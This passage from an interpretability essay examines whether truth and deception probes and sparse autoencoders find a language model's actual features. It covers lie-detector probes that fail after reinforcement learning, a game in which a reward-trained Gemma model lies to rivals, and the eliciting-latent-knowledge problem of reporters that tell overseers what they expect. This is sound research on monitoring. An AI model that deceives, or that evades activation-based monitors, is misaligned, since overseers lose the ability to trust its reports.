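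The result of removing a direction can be misleading. If nothing changes, the model may also carry the same information along another direction. If something changes, the cause may be another feature whose direction overlaps with the one removed. For example, in the triangular arrangement of French, recipes and computer code, removing the French direction lowers the reading for a plain recipe from 1 to ¾.

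*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some truth directions work across many kinds of statement, while others work in only one domain. The angle between two directions, adjusted for how the activations spread out, predicts how well a probe trained in one domain will do in another (R² of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Although probes can use the general directions in more domains, intervening along the domain-specific ones changes the model's behaviour more effectively. The paper suggests that a general direction may be a blend of several specific ones, and that the model uses only the specific ones.

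If that is right, the probe trained on the human label "true" found a direction that is useful for monitoring but isn't a feature of the model in the sense used here. The researcher would then have attributed to the model a named feature it doesn't have, which is a different mistake from overlooking an unnamed one.

### How far do probes generalize?

Much recent work tests probes for deception, because a lie detector that reads activations would be useful. The results vary widely, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) collects several of them. In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and others reported AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on strategic deception held out from training. In 2026 Taufeeque and others found that the average AUC outside the training domain fell to 0.376, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, after reinforcement learning that had never targeted the probe. Natarajan and others reported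 0.374 for models whose prompts induced them to deceive.

Some of these failures may be easy to repair. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested probes on Google's Gemma 3 models and attributed the failures to narrow training data. Probes trained on more writing styles had an average AUC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from training, both in a small model and in one several times larger. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) instead proposes aiming probes at the character a model is playing, on the theory that behaviour carries over between situations through that character.

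More varied examples help only if some of them separate the labelled property from the other properties the probe could be detecting. If the labelled property is truth, those may be the examples that nobody can label.

### True, or what a person would call true

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, an Alignment Research Center report on how to get a model to state the information it holds. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after various actions, and it chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of its plans are too complicated for people to follow. A robber could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. If the AI predicts that video because it has inferred that the robber will tamper with the camera,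 then information about the tampering must be somewhere in its internals.

Christiano and colleagues want to train a reporter, an add-on that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" from the AI's internals. It is more elaborate than a linear probe, but it also takes activations as input and learns from labels that people supply. They describe two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator converts what the AI has computed into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that answer.

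A researcher can't use accuracy to tell the two reporters apart. In a hypothetical example, people label 10,000 easy cases, all correctly, and both reporters get every case right. Both would also do equally well on any number of held-out cases of the same kind. If the researcher thought the two equally likely beforehand, she should still think so afterwards, because she would expect perfect accuracy from either.

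Suppose that in 200 of 1,000 harder cases the diamond is gone but the video looks fine. The direct translator is right in all 1,000 cases and the human simulator in 800. But the researcher's labels come from people who watch the video, so measured against them, the human simulator scores 100 per cent and the direct translator, the honest reporter, scores 80 per cent.

Labelling mistakes push training further towards the human simulator. If people mislabel 50 of the original 10,000 cases, the human simulator makes the same 50 mistakes and still scores 100 per cent, while the direct translator scores 99.5.

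One remedy is for researchers to stage thefts and tamper with the camera themselves, so that they know the right answer even though the video misleads. This would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but it covers only the kinds of tampering that people can think of and carry out. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of richer datasets and argue that none solves the problem in the worst case.

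Another approach is to restrict which reporters training can produce. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discuss rewarding reporters whose answers depend more on the AI's internal state, since a human simulator ignores most of it. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation consistent with the video, then describes that situation. Its answers depend heavily on the internal state but don't report what the AI has worked out.

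The AI may not have its own concept for "the diamond is still there", even though people grasp it easily. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the AI stores what is at each point in space and has no separate variable for the diamond's location, so the direct translator has to check the points and compute the answer. Even an honest reporter can therefore return a human concept that it has assembled from other features, without identifying those features.

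### Perfect scores in a small game

The same ambiguity occurs in real models. Jayabahu built a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and someone then asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

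A version of Gemma 2 trained by reward lied to rivals on every test trial. A truth probe trained on ally conversations had an AUC of just 0.006 on the rival ones, meaning it almost always scored true and false in the wrong order. With rivals, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the true bit, so the same probe has an AUC of 0.994 as a detector of the prescribed answer. Its low AUC for truth is therefore not evidence that the model had learned to hide the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit perfectly, but it had about twice as many training examples and may have been reading a copy of the bit from the prompt, so the experiment shows only that the information was still there.

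The probes didn't always follow the prescribed answer. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, probes trained on ally conversations tracked the truth fairly well, with AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969. In another test, Jayabahu compared two probes on one model, one trained with the prompt under test and the other with a standard prompt. Both were perfectly accurate on held-out ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

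Jayabahu could resolve the ambiguity because the game's designer knows the bit. In the vault, nobody knows the right answer for the cases that matter. Truth is also a relatively easy case, because people have a word for it and can name its main rival. With an unnamed feature, a researcher wouldn't know which rivals to rule out.

### Searching for truth without labels

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed searching for truth without human labels, using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true and one of them must be. They thought few other features in a language model would behave like this.

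Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from yes-or-no questions. For each question the researcher writes two versions, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and collects the model's activation for each. The most obvious difference between the versions is the last word. To remove it, she subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version. She then fits a linear probe that turns each activation into a probability that the statement is true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Instead of matching labels, the fitting makes the sum of two terms as small as possible:

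- consistency: [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²
- confidence: (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a useless probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would satisfy it. That probe fails the confidence term, which is small only when at least one version gets a probability near 0. A probe that outputs 0 for everything would satisfy the confidence term but fail the consistency term. Both terms are zero only when one version gets a probability of 1 and the other gets 0.

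| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The top two rows have the same sum but opposite answers. The method can sort questions into two groups but can't identify which group is "Yes", so Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever assignment of "Yes" and "No" gave the higher accuracy.

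Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe trained without labels answered 71.2 per cent of questions correctly. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained with labels gave 83.7. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy dropped from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the probe's accuracy did not fall. They caution that the unusual prompt itself may have confused the model, since correctly answered questions had a similar effect.

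### Bananas and sheds

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the logic of negation doesn't single out truth. A probe can track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, by answering p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the property holds, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, and a probe for truth can't achieve a lower loss.

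The proof shows that such probes exist, but it doesn't show that fitting will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments on film reviews, which the method normally sorts into positive and negative. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent, no better than guessing, and many of the probes instead sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word.

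In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another, Alice disliked capitalism and always gave wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting points, matched Alice's wrong answers on questions about companies while doing well on other topics.

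Small changes in wording also affected accuracy. On questions that invite common misconceptions, it improved when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally. If the probe were detecting the model's knowledge, the added instructions shouldn't make a difference.

The consistency term may contribute little. A simpler method looks only for the direction along which the paired activations differ most. In Burns and colleagues' tests it reached 70.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.2 per cent for the method with the consistency term. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two methods agreed on more answers than their accuracies would predict, and concluded that the methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

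The probe trained without labels failed as a lie detector, but it found something its method was not designed to look for, which is more encouraging for the question of unnamed features. However, Farquhar and colleagues recognized "banana or shed" because they had added those words to the prompts. If the most prominent feature had been one that nobody has a word for, a researcher would have seen only a truth probe with poor accuracy.

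Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a model contains so few truth-like features that researchers could list them all and pick out the right one. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet, and each of those sets of beliefs would look consistent. They expect future methods to avoid arbitrary features, such as whether a prompt contains the word "banana" or "shed", but still to confuse a model's knowledge with the beliefs of someone it is simulating.

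*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) and *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) both build on the method, and the latter keeps the same two terms. *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) applies the simpler method to comparisons, such as which of two summaries is better. On six datasets and four families of models, it agreed with human judges more closely than the models' own answers did in all but one case, and probes with labels did better still. This success does not address the hard problem, because the aim was to match human judgement, and a probe could do that by tracking what a person would say.

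These methods also depend on people, even though they don't use labels. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, someone still has to write data with clear positive and negative versions, so the search covers only differences between those versions. Sparse autoencoders don't need such pairs, but they often have no latent for a concept that a researcher cares about.

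## What does dictionary learning assume in place of labels?

To train a sparse autoencoder, a researcher runs a large amount of text through a model, records one layer's activations, and has the autoencoder break each activation into parts and rebuild it from them. With h for an activation, the two steps are:

- encoder: z = ReLU(W·h + c)
- decoder: ĥ = D·z + b

The list z has one number for each latent, and the columns of D are the latents' directions d₁, d₂ and so on. The rebuilt activation ĥ is therefore z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … plus a constant b. Because the ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, each latent is either off or on with some positive strength. Training adjusts W, c, D and b to make this loss as small as possible on average:

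‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the strengths of the active latents. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much error to accept in exchange for fewer active latents. Every direction must have length 1. Otherwise, as Dorrell (2026) explains in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, the autoencoder could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening its directions and shrinking the strengths to match.

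One autoencoder in *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) has about 16,000 latents, of which about 59 are active at a time. Among the variants, TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values in z. Batch TopK applies the limit across a whole batch of activations, so some activations can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Matryoshka autoencoders must also rebuild the activation from smaller, nested portions of the dictionary.

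### Why reconstruction isn't enough

Good reconstruction doesn't show that the directions are the right ones. Suppose h = Dz exactly, and let R be any invertible matrix, meaning one that mixes the latents in a way another matrix, R⁻¹, can undo. Then h = (DR)(R⁻¹z), so the dictionary DR has different directions but also reconstructs h exactly.

For example, suppose a layer has two numbers, and the model represents "French" as (1, 0) and "recipe" as (0, 1). The true dictionary has these two directions, and a rival dictionary has (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). In this example, strengths can be negative, and the penalty is the sum of their absolute values. A French novel has a penalty of 1 with the true dictionary and 0.71 + 0.71 = 1.41 with the rival. A French recipe, (1, 1), has a penalty of 2 with the true dictionary but 1.41 with the rival, because it lies along the rival's first direction.

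If every text is French, a recipe or both, and a share p of them are both, the true dictionary's penalty averages 1 + p and the rival's is always 1.41. The true dictionary therefore has the lower penalty only if fewer than about 41 per cent of the texts are French recipes. Because the penalty is the only basis for choosing between the two dictionaries here, the method picks the true one only if the features seldom occur together.

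### When sparse coding provably works

Mathematicians have studied this problem for decades as sparse coding and compressed sensing. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) applies those results to neural networks. Suppose there are N true features, at most K of them are active at once, and the layer's activation consists of M numbers. If the features' directions are known and suitably spread out, we can work out each feature's strength from the activation with high probability, as long as M is larger than a constant times K·log(N/K).

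The size of layer needed depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many there are in total. Ignoring the constant factor, a million features with 50 active at once need about 495 numbers, so a layer of 4,000 is more than large enough. With 1,000 active at once, they need about 6,900, and the same layer is too small.

The *spark* of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that can cancel out when each is given a suitable nonzero weight. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the standard result that if the spark is greater than 2m, no activation can be built from m or fewer directions in two different ways. If there were two ways, subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2m directions that cancel out, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2m.

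The three arrows for French, recipes and computer code, 120 degrees apart, have a spark of 3. The spark must be more than twice the number of active features to identify them uniquely, so 3 is enough for one active feature but not for two. For example, French plus recipe gives the same activation as computer code with a strength of −1. Forbidding negative strengths removes that ambiguity, but a text with all three features at equal strength still gives the same activation as a text with none.

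An autoencoder also has to learn the directions, which is harder. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, summarize the classical theory as typically assuming that features turn on and off independently and that their directions overlap little. Sparse coding can recover the true directions if these assumptions hold closely enough, each activation really is a sum of a few of the directions, and the algorithm finds the best solution. Even then, the order and scale of the recovered directions are arbitrary, and the method doesn't name them.

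These guarantees don't directly apply to sparse autoencoders. The theory assumes a search for the best combination of directions for each activation, but a sparse autoencoder's encoder computes every strength in a single step. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that this nearly linear encoder is too simple to learn the solutions the theory covers. Klindt and colleagues report a proof that such encoders don't achieve optimal recovery, and they found that more flexible encoders do better.

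Some proofs cover autoencoders themselves, but they need strong assumptions. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) studies artificial features that are independent and identically distributed. Dorrell summarizes the result as showing that autoencoders recover the features when they are extremely sparse and no two directions point even partly the same way. Nobody can check conditions like these directly on a language model, because nobody has a list of its true directions. Even for a known dictionary, nobody knows an efficient general method for computing the spark, the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent.

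### Features that depend on other features

Independence fails whenever one feature implies another. Every dog is an animal, and the word "short" always starts with S.

Let A and B be perpendicular directions of length 1, where A stands for "starts with S" and B for the word "short". On "short", the activation is A + B. The true dictionary uses both latents at strength 1, so its sparsity penalty is 2. If the merged direction (A + B)/√2, which also has length 1, replaces B, it can rebuild A + B perfectly by itself at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. On any other word that starts with S, both dictionaries use A alone and have a penalty of 1.

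If 20 per cent of inputs contain A alone and 5 per cent contain both, the average penalty is 0.30 for the true dictionary and 0.271 for the merged one. The merged dictionary has a lower loss at any value of λ, and this would still be true if the child feature were much rarer, so more data of the same kind won't help.

Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders with four latents on activations made from four artificial features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only with another (the parent), the autoencoder showed what they call absorption: the parent's latent stopped responding whenever the child was present, and the child's latent took on the parent's direction as well as its own. The other two features, which remained independent, were unaffected.

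Absorption can occur without a strict hierarchy. When the child feature occurred with its parent 95 per cent of the time and alone otherwise, the parent's latent still responded more weakly in the child's presence. Absorption also appeared in a batch TopK autoencoder, which doesn't penalise activation strength, because merging two directions frees a place for another latent.

The "short" example comes from a real language model, Google's Gemma 2. One latent responded to most words starting with S but not to "short". A latent for the word "short" responded instead, and it also carried the information about the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent's direction, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

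Absorption can make a familiar feature look unfamiliar. No one has a word for "starts with S, unless the word is 'short'", and with enough absorbed exceptions nobody could guess the rule from examples. A researcher who didn't already know about first letters might mistake such a latent for a nonhuman concept, when it is a human concept with some cases removed by the autoencoder.

Dorrell shows that, whatever process produced the data, an optimal dictionary never contains a feature that turns on only while another is active. This also explains why a single latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) in a small dictionary splits into separate latents for its digits and letters in a larger one. Such splitting is little evidence about whether the model itself has a general feature for base64, because the method would break up the hierarchy either way.

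Researchers have tried to adapt the method to hierarchies. The Matryoshka objective pushes the smallest portion of the dictionary to contain broad features that work by themselves. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) instead replaces the one-step encoder with an older algorithm, matching pursuit. Matching pursuit picks the direction that best matches the activation, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats on what is left. If "animal" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (0, 1), the activation (3, 2) first yields "animal" with strength 3, and the remainder (0, 2) then yields "dog" with strength 2.

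On an artificial tree of concepts, this method preserved both the similarities within each level and the separation between levels, unlike existing autoencoders, including those with hierarchical objectives. But the researchers designed the tree with levels at right angles to each other, which suits an algorithm that looks for something new at each step. Matching one structure better doesn't make the method neutral. If the dictionary contained a merged direction such as (0.71, 0.71), the algorithm would pick it first for an activation of (3, 2).

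### Features with more than one dimension

Autoencoders give each latent a single direction, but a model may use a feature that spans a plane. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that several language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle, in calendar order, and that the months also form a circle.

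Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible only if no rotation or shift of its axes splits it into two independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Unlike latitude and longitude, which can vary independently, the two coordinates of a point on a circle can't count as separate features, because knowing one leaves at most two possible values for the other. Interventions on two models suggested that the models use these circles in calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday.

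The sparsity penalty discourages an autoencoder from representing the circle with two axes. If Monday lies along one axis, Tuesday is about 51 degrees from it and needs strengths of 0.62 and 0.78, which add up to a penalty of 1.40. Giving Tuesday its own direction would reduce the penalty to 1. The autoencoder therefore tends to learn many overlapping directions for different parts of the circle. Engels and colleagues recovered the circles by grouping latents with similar directions and examining what each group reconstructed together.

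In this case the method has split one unusual object into latents with everyday names. Someone who read the latents one by one would find "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on, and could miss the arrangement the model uses to calculate.

Researchers now dispute how much of the circle is meaningful. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Activations in later layers changed little near each of the seven days and rapidly between them. Engels and colleagues had found that mentioning an early or late hour shifts a day towards its neighbour, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found that these shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy", which don't mention time, shifted days about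 as much as the hours did. In ordinary text, activations also clustered around the seven days and left the space between them empty.

A list of seven latents may therefore describe weekdays more accurately than a smooth ring does, though it still omits which days are neighbours. The general problem remains for quantities that do vary continuously. A set of separate directions can approximate any smooth shape, or manifold, but the number of directions then depends on the dictionary rather than the model.

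### Parts that don't simply add up

The autoencoder rebuilds each activation by adding features together, and this often works surprisingly well. Klindt and colleagues gave an image network one picture of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both. The sum of its activations for the first two pictures was close to its activation for the third.

Adding feature directions together loses information about which property belongs to which object. A scene with a blue triangle and a red square has the same four features ("blue", "triangle", "red" and "square") as a scene with a blue square and a red triangle. If the activation were only the sum of those four directions, it would be identical for both scenes. A model that distinguishes them must represent something else, such as a separate feature for "blue triangle" or a link between colour and position.

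An autoencoder can learn a "blue triangle" latent, but this doesn't show whether the model represents the colour and shape as a unit or combines them by some rule. Other representations may not be sums of fixed directions. Costa, Fel and colleagues cite a small network that learned "onion-like" representations in a copying task. No single linear reading can access these representations.

### How many latents, and trained on what?

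The researcher has to choose the number of latents before training. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) emphasizes that this setting is distinct from the unknown number of features in the model.

Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own direction at right angles to the rest. An autoencoder with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, can describe any coloured shape with a sparsity penalty of 2. With nine latents, it can give each combination its own latent, which reduces the penalty to 1.41. The larger dictionary has a lower loss but no longer shows the simple structure that the model was using. Dorrell proves that in the limit of a very wide dictionary, every distinct direction in the data gets its own latent, so the dictionary would be little more than a list of the inputs.

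A dictionary that is too small can miss rare features, even ones that are important to the model. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, show that if all features are either on or off, an autoencoder with N latents does best by learning the N most common features.

Even a larger dictionary may miss some features. Autoencoders trained on an artificial circle kept reducing their loss by using more latents, up to dozens, each covering a shorter arc. In a simulation where one very common feature kept taking up latents in this way, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. When the artificial shapes also varied in their distance from the centre, the autoencoders stopped adding latents early. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case is closer to real models.

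Because common features come first, a dictionary depends heavily on its training text and describes the model on that particular text. A feature that is active only on chemical formulas will get no latent if the text contains no chemistry. Dorrell found that real autoencoders met his conditions for an optimal dictionary on their training data, but increasingly failed them on more distant data.

People wrote most of that text and decided what to collect, so human interests affect which features an autoencoder finds. But an autoencoder is more likely to find common features, whether or not they have names. A nameless pattern that occurs on one in ten web pages would get a latent long before *gezelligheid* would.

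### The strong feature hypothesis

Sceptics of dictionary learning often have in mind a more ambitious claim than any of these assumptions, called the strong feature hypothesis. It holds that everything a model computes with is a direction, and that each direction stands for one thing people can understand on its own. If this were true, a large enough dictionary would completely describe the model, and safety researchers could look through it for anything dangerous.

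The part about human understanding could be false even if the part about directions were true. For example, a computer program that repeats a step ten times keeps a count of the repetitions. The counter is a definite variable, but it doesn't correspond to any property of the program's input. If a language model had a direction for something similar, an autoencoder might recover it, but a researcher could spend weeks studying the texts that activate it without seeing what they had in common. To understand the direction, she would have to work out the procedure that uses it.

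A different objection to the claim about directions is that some of a network's knowledge may lie in how it computes rather than in stored records. A chess program may choose a move because a search through many possible continuations favoured it. The program stores the choice but need not store a reason for it. Some knowledge also has to work without stored rules. If a network used a stored rule for how a knight moves, another part of the network would have to apply it. That part might use a second rule, but the chain can't go on forever, so at some point the knowledge has to lie in the computation itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge tacit.

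A search still has to store intermediate results, such as the value of each position it compares, and these could be features. But a complete list of the values wouldn't by itself explain how the program produced them. Researchers who judge a dictionary by how many of its latents people can interpret are relying on part of the strong hypothesis, even if hardly anyone believes all of it.

Autoencoders are useful even if directions are the best account of only some concepts. The hypothesis is already hard to test, because a latent that makes no sense to anyone may be only a by-product of the method. Its defenders can also widen "feature" to include circles and other shapes, but the hypothesis then rules out less and becomes even harder to test.

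### A preference for shape

The autoencoder's loss does not refer to human concepts. Suppose the property behind every direction were replaced with one that no person could grasp, but each direction was still active as often, as strongly and together with the same others. The activations would be the same lists of numbers, so training would produce the same dictionary. A feature without a name is therefore as easy to recover as one for "French" if it has the same pattern of activity.

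Dictionary learning assumes that each feature is a single direction that is usually inactive and adds to other directions without depending on them. Many familiar concepts don't fit this description. The first letter of a word, the days of the week, and a blue triangle next to a red square are easy for people to understand but can cause difficulties for autoencoders.

Many words name things that are either present or absent, and mostly absent, as "recipe" does. Named concepts may therefore fit dictionary learning's assumptions more often than a model's features in general do. If so, an autoencoder could learn a dictionary full of familiar latents from a model whose other features are mostly unfamiliar, while missing or breaking up many of them.

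Human judgement can also enter after training. Klindt and colleagues suggest checking whether sparse coding has succeeded by measuring how interpretable its results are, on the assumption that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them. This assumption is reasonable for features such as elephants and pink balls, but the test would count against a correctly recovered feature that nobody understands. If a researcher trains ten autoencoders with different settings and keeps the one whose latents make the most sense, she has used human concepts to choose the dictionary, even though she labelled no texts.

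## Do learned dictionaries find the units the model uses?

No sparse autoencoder trained on a real language model reconstructs the model's activations perfectly. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight of them on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents. Making the dictionary 128 times larger reduced the average error by a little over half, from 2.72 to 1.14. The remaining error is the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, and it may include features the autoencoder has missed, whether or not they have names.

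### What the dictionary leaves out

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) call this remainder dark matter. Using existing autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they measured how well a linear rule could predict the error, h − ĥ, from the activation h.

A linear rule can predict the autoencoder's error if the dictionary only lacks a direction. In the earlier example of a layer with "French" at (1, 0) and "recipe" at (0, 1), an autoencoder with a latent only for "French" rebuilds a French recipe, (1, 1), as (1, 0), so the error is (0, 1). For every text, the error is the activation with its first number set to 0, which a linear rule can compute. If the autoencoder instead has both latents and makes errors only on French recipes, a linear rule can't predict those errors. A linear rule that correctly predicts no error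 for French novels, English recipes and all other English texts must also predict no error for French recipes.

On average, about half of an autoencoder's error was linearly predictable, but the share ranged from 15 to 72 per cent. Linear rules predicted the size of the error better than its direction, accounting for 70 to 95 per cent of the variation in size. Larger dictionaries also did poorly on mostly the same words as smaller ones.

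The predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, so Engels, Smith and Tegmark suspect that it contains the features the autoencoder has not yet learned. At the middle layers they examined most closely, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant when the number of active latents was fixed, while at some other layers it fell a little. A new autoencoder trained only on the unpredictable part had worse reconstructions than one trained only on the predictable part, and its latents were harder to interpret. A more thorough search for the best latents reduced the total error slightly but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged, so the autoencoder's one-step encoder is probably not the main cause of that part.

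If they are right, a larger dictionary would recover some of the missing features. But the constant part may not be a sum of a few directions, in which case a larger dictionary of the same kind wouldn't help. The model uses both parts. When Engels, Smith and Tegmark replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model predicted text less well, and adding back either part of the error improved its predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

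The features a dictionary misses can be ordinary. Leask and colleagues' dictionary of 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and their dictionary of 768 had nothing like it. On inputs where that latent was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger one's was only 0.29 higher. Nobody knows how much of the information that dictionaries leave out, often called "dark matter", corresponds to features humans have names for. But if the model uses some of that information, a dictionary full of familiar latents is weak evidence that the model has only familiar features.

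### The same data with a different seed

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed. If an autoencoder discovers features that are really in the model, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They then matched the latents in the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity.

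They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. A latent counted as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less, for both its encoder weights and its decoder direction. In a space of hundreds of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular, so a cosine that high is unlikely to arise by chance. In Pythia 160M, a small open language model, the two dictionaries of about 33,000 latents shared 42 per cent of them. In Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, they shared 30 per cent.

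Training more autoencoders reduced the share of unshared latents only slowly. With nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35 per cent of an average dictionary's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these latents were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and the latent paired with it in another dictionary was almost unrelated. A single autoencoder therefore misses features that a different seed would have produced, including some that people can easily describe.

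How many latents reappear across training runs depends heavily on the type of autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose mostly used the TopK variant, which fixes the number of active latents. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used a sparsity penalty and smaller dictionaries had found more than 90 per cent of latents shared between runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off between stability and accurate reconstruction of the activations. They called a latent stable if a similar direction reappeared in at least 95 per cent of other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. At one layer of GPT-2, with roughly 60 latents active at a time, 52 per cent of TopK latents were stable and 10 per cent unstable. With a sparsity penalty, 81 per cent were stable and 0.3 per cent unstable, but the autoencoder accounted for 83 per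 cent of the variation in the activations, compared with 89 per cent for TopK. Longer training reduced the unstable share of TopK latents, but it levelled off at about 8 per cent.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders to find out what the unstable latents are. Individually, these latents had little effect on the reconstructions or the model's predictions. Removing them hardly changed either one, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the unstable ones being active less often. The unstable latents tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11 per cent of those of stable ones.

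Together, the directions of the unstable latents filled much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not simply noise. This region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable latents filled, and each run divided it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space, confining 20 of the features to a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in almost every run, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows one way instability can arise, but they caution that real unstable latents may have other causes.

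In such a region, a researcher might find a latent that she can't make sense of because the autoencoder has learned an arbitrary direction that doesn't match any of the model's own features. She can check for this by retraining the autoencoder with a few new seeds. If this is the problem, she would do better to study the region as a whole.

### Larger dictionaries

Researchers once hoped that an autoencoder with enough latents would learn the true list of features. Leask and colleagues call the units in such a list canonical. The list would have to be unique and complete, and its units would have to be atomic, meaning that they don't break down into smaller ones.

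To test completeness, researchers moved latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Adding a latent with no close match in the smaller dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, because the smaller dictionary had lacked that information. Adding a latent that did have a close match usually made the reconstruction worse, because the same information was then included twice, so the researchers had to remove the match when they added the latent. Some latents in the larger dictionary closely matched several in the smaller one, which suggested that the larger dictionary had combined them.

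"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents can be broken into smaller units by training a second autoencoder on the directions of the first one's 49,152 GPT-2 latents. The second autoencoder rebuilt each direction from a few of 2,304 "meta-latents". A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German things and words beginning with a capital E. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, saw only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, it picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary autoencoder of about the same size.

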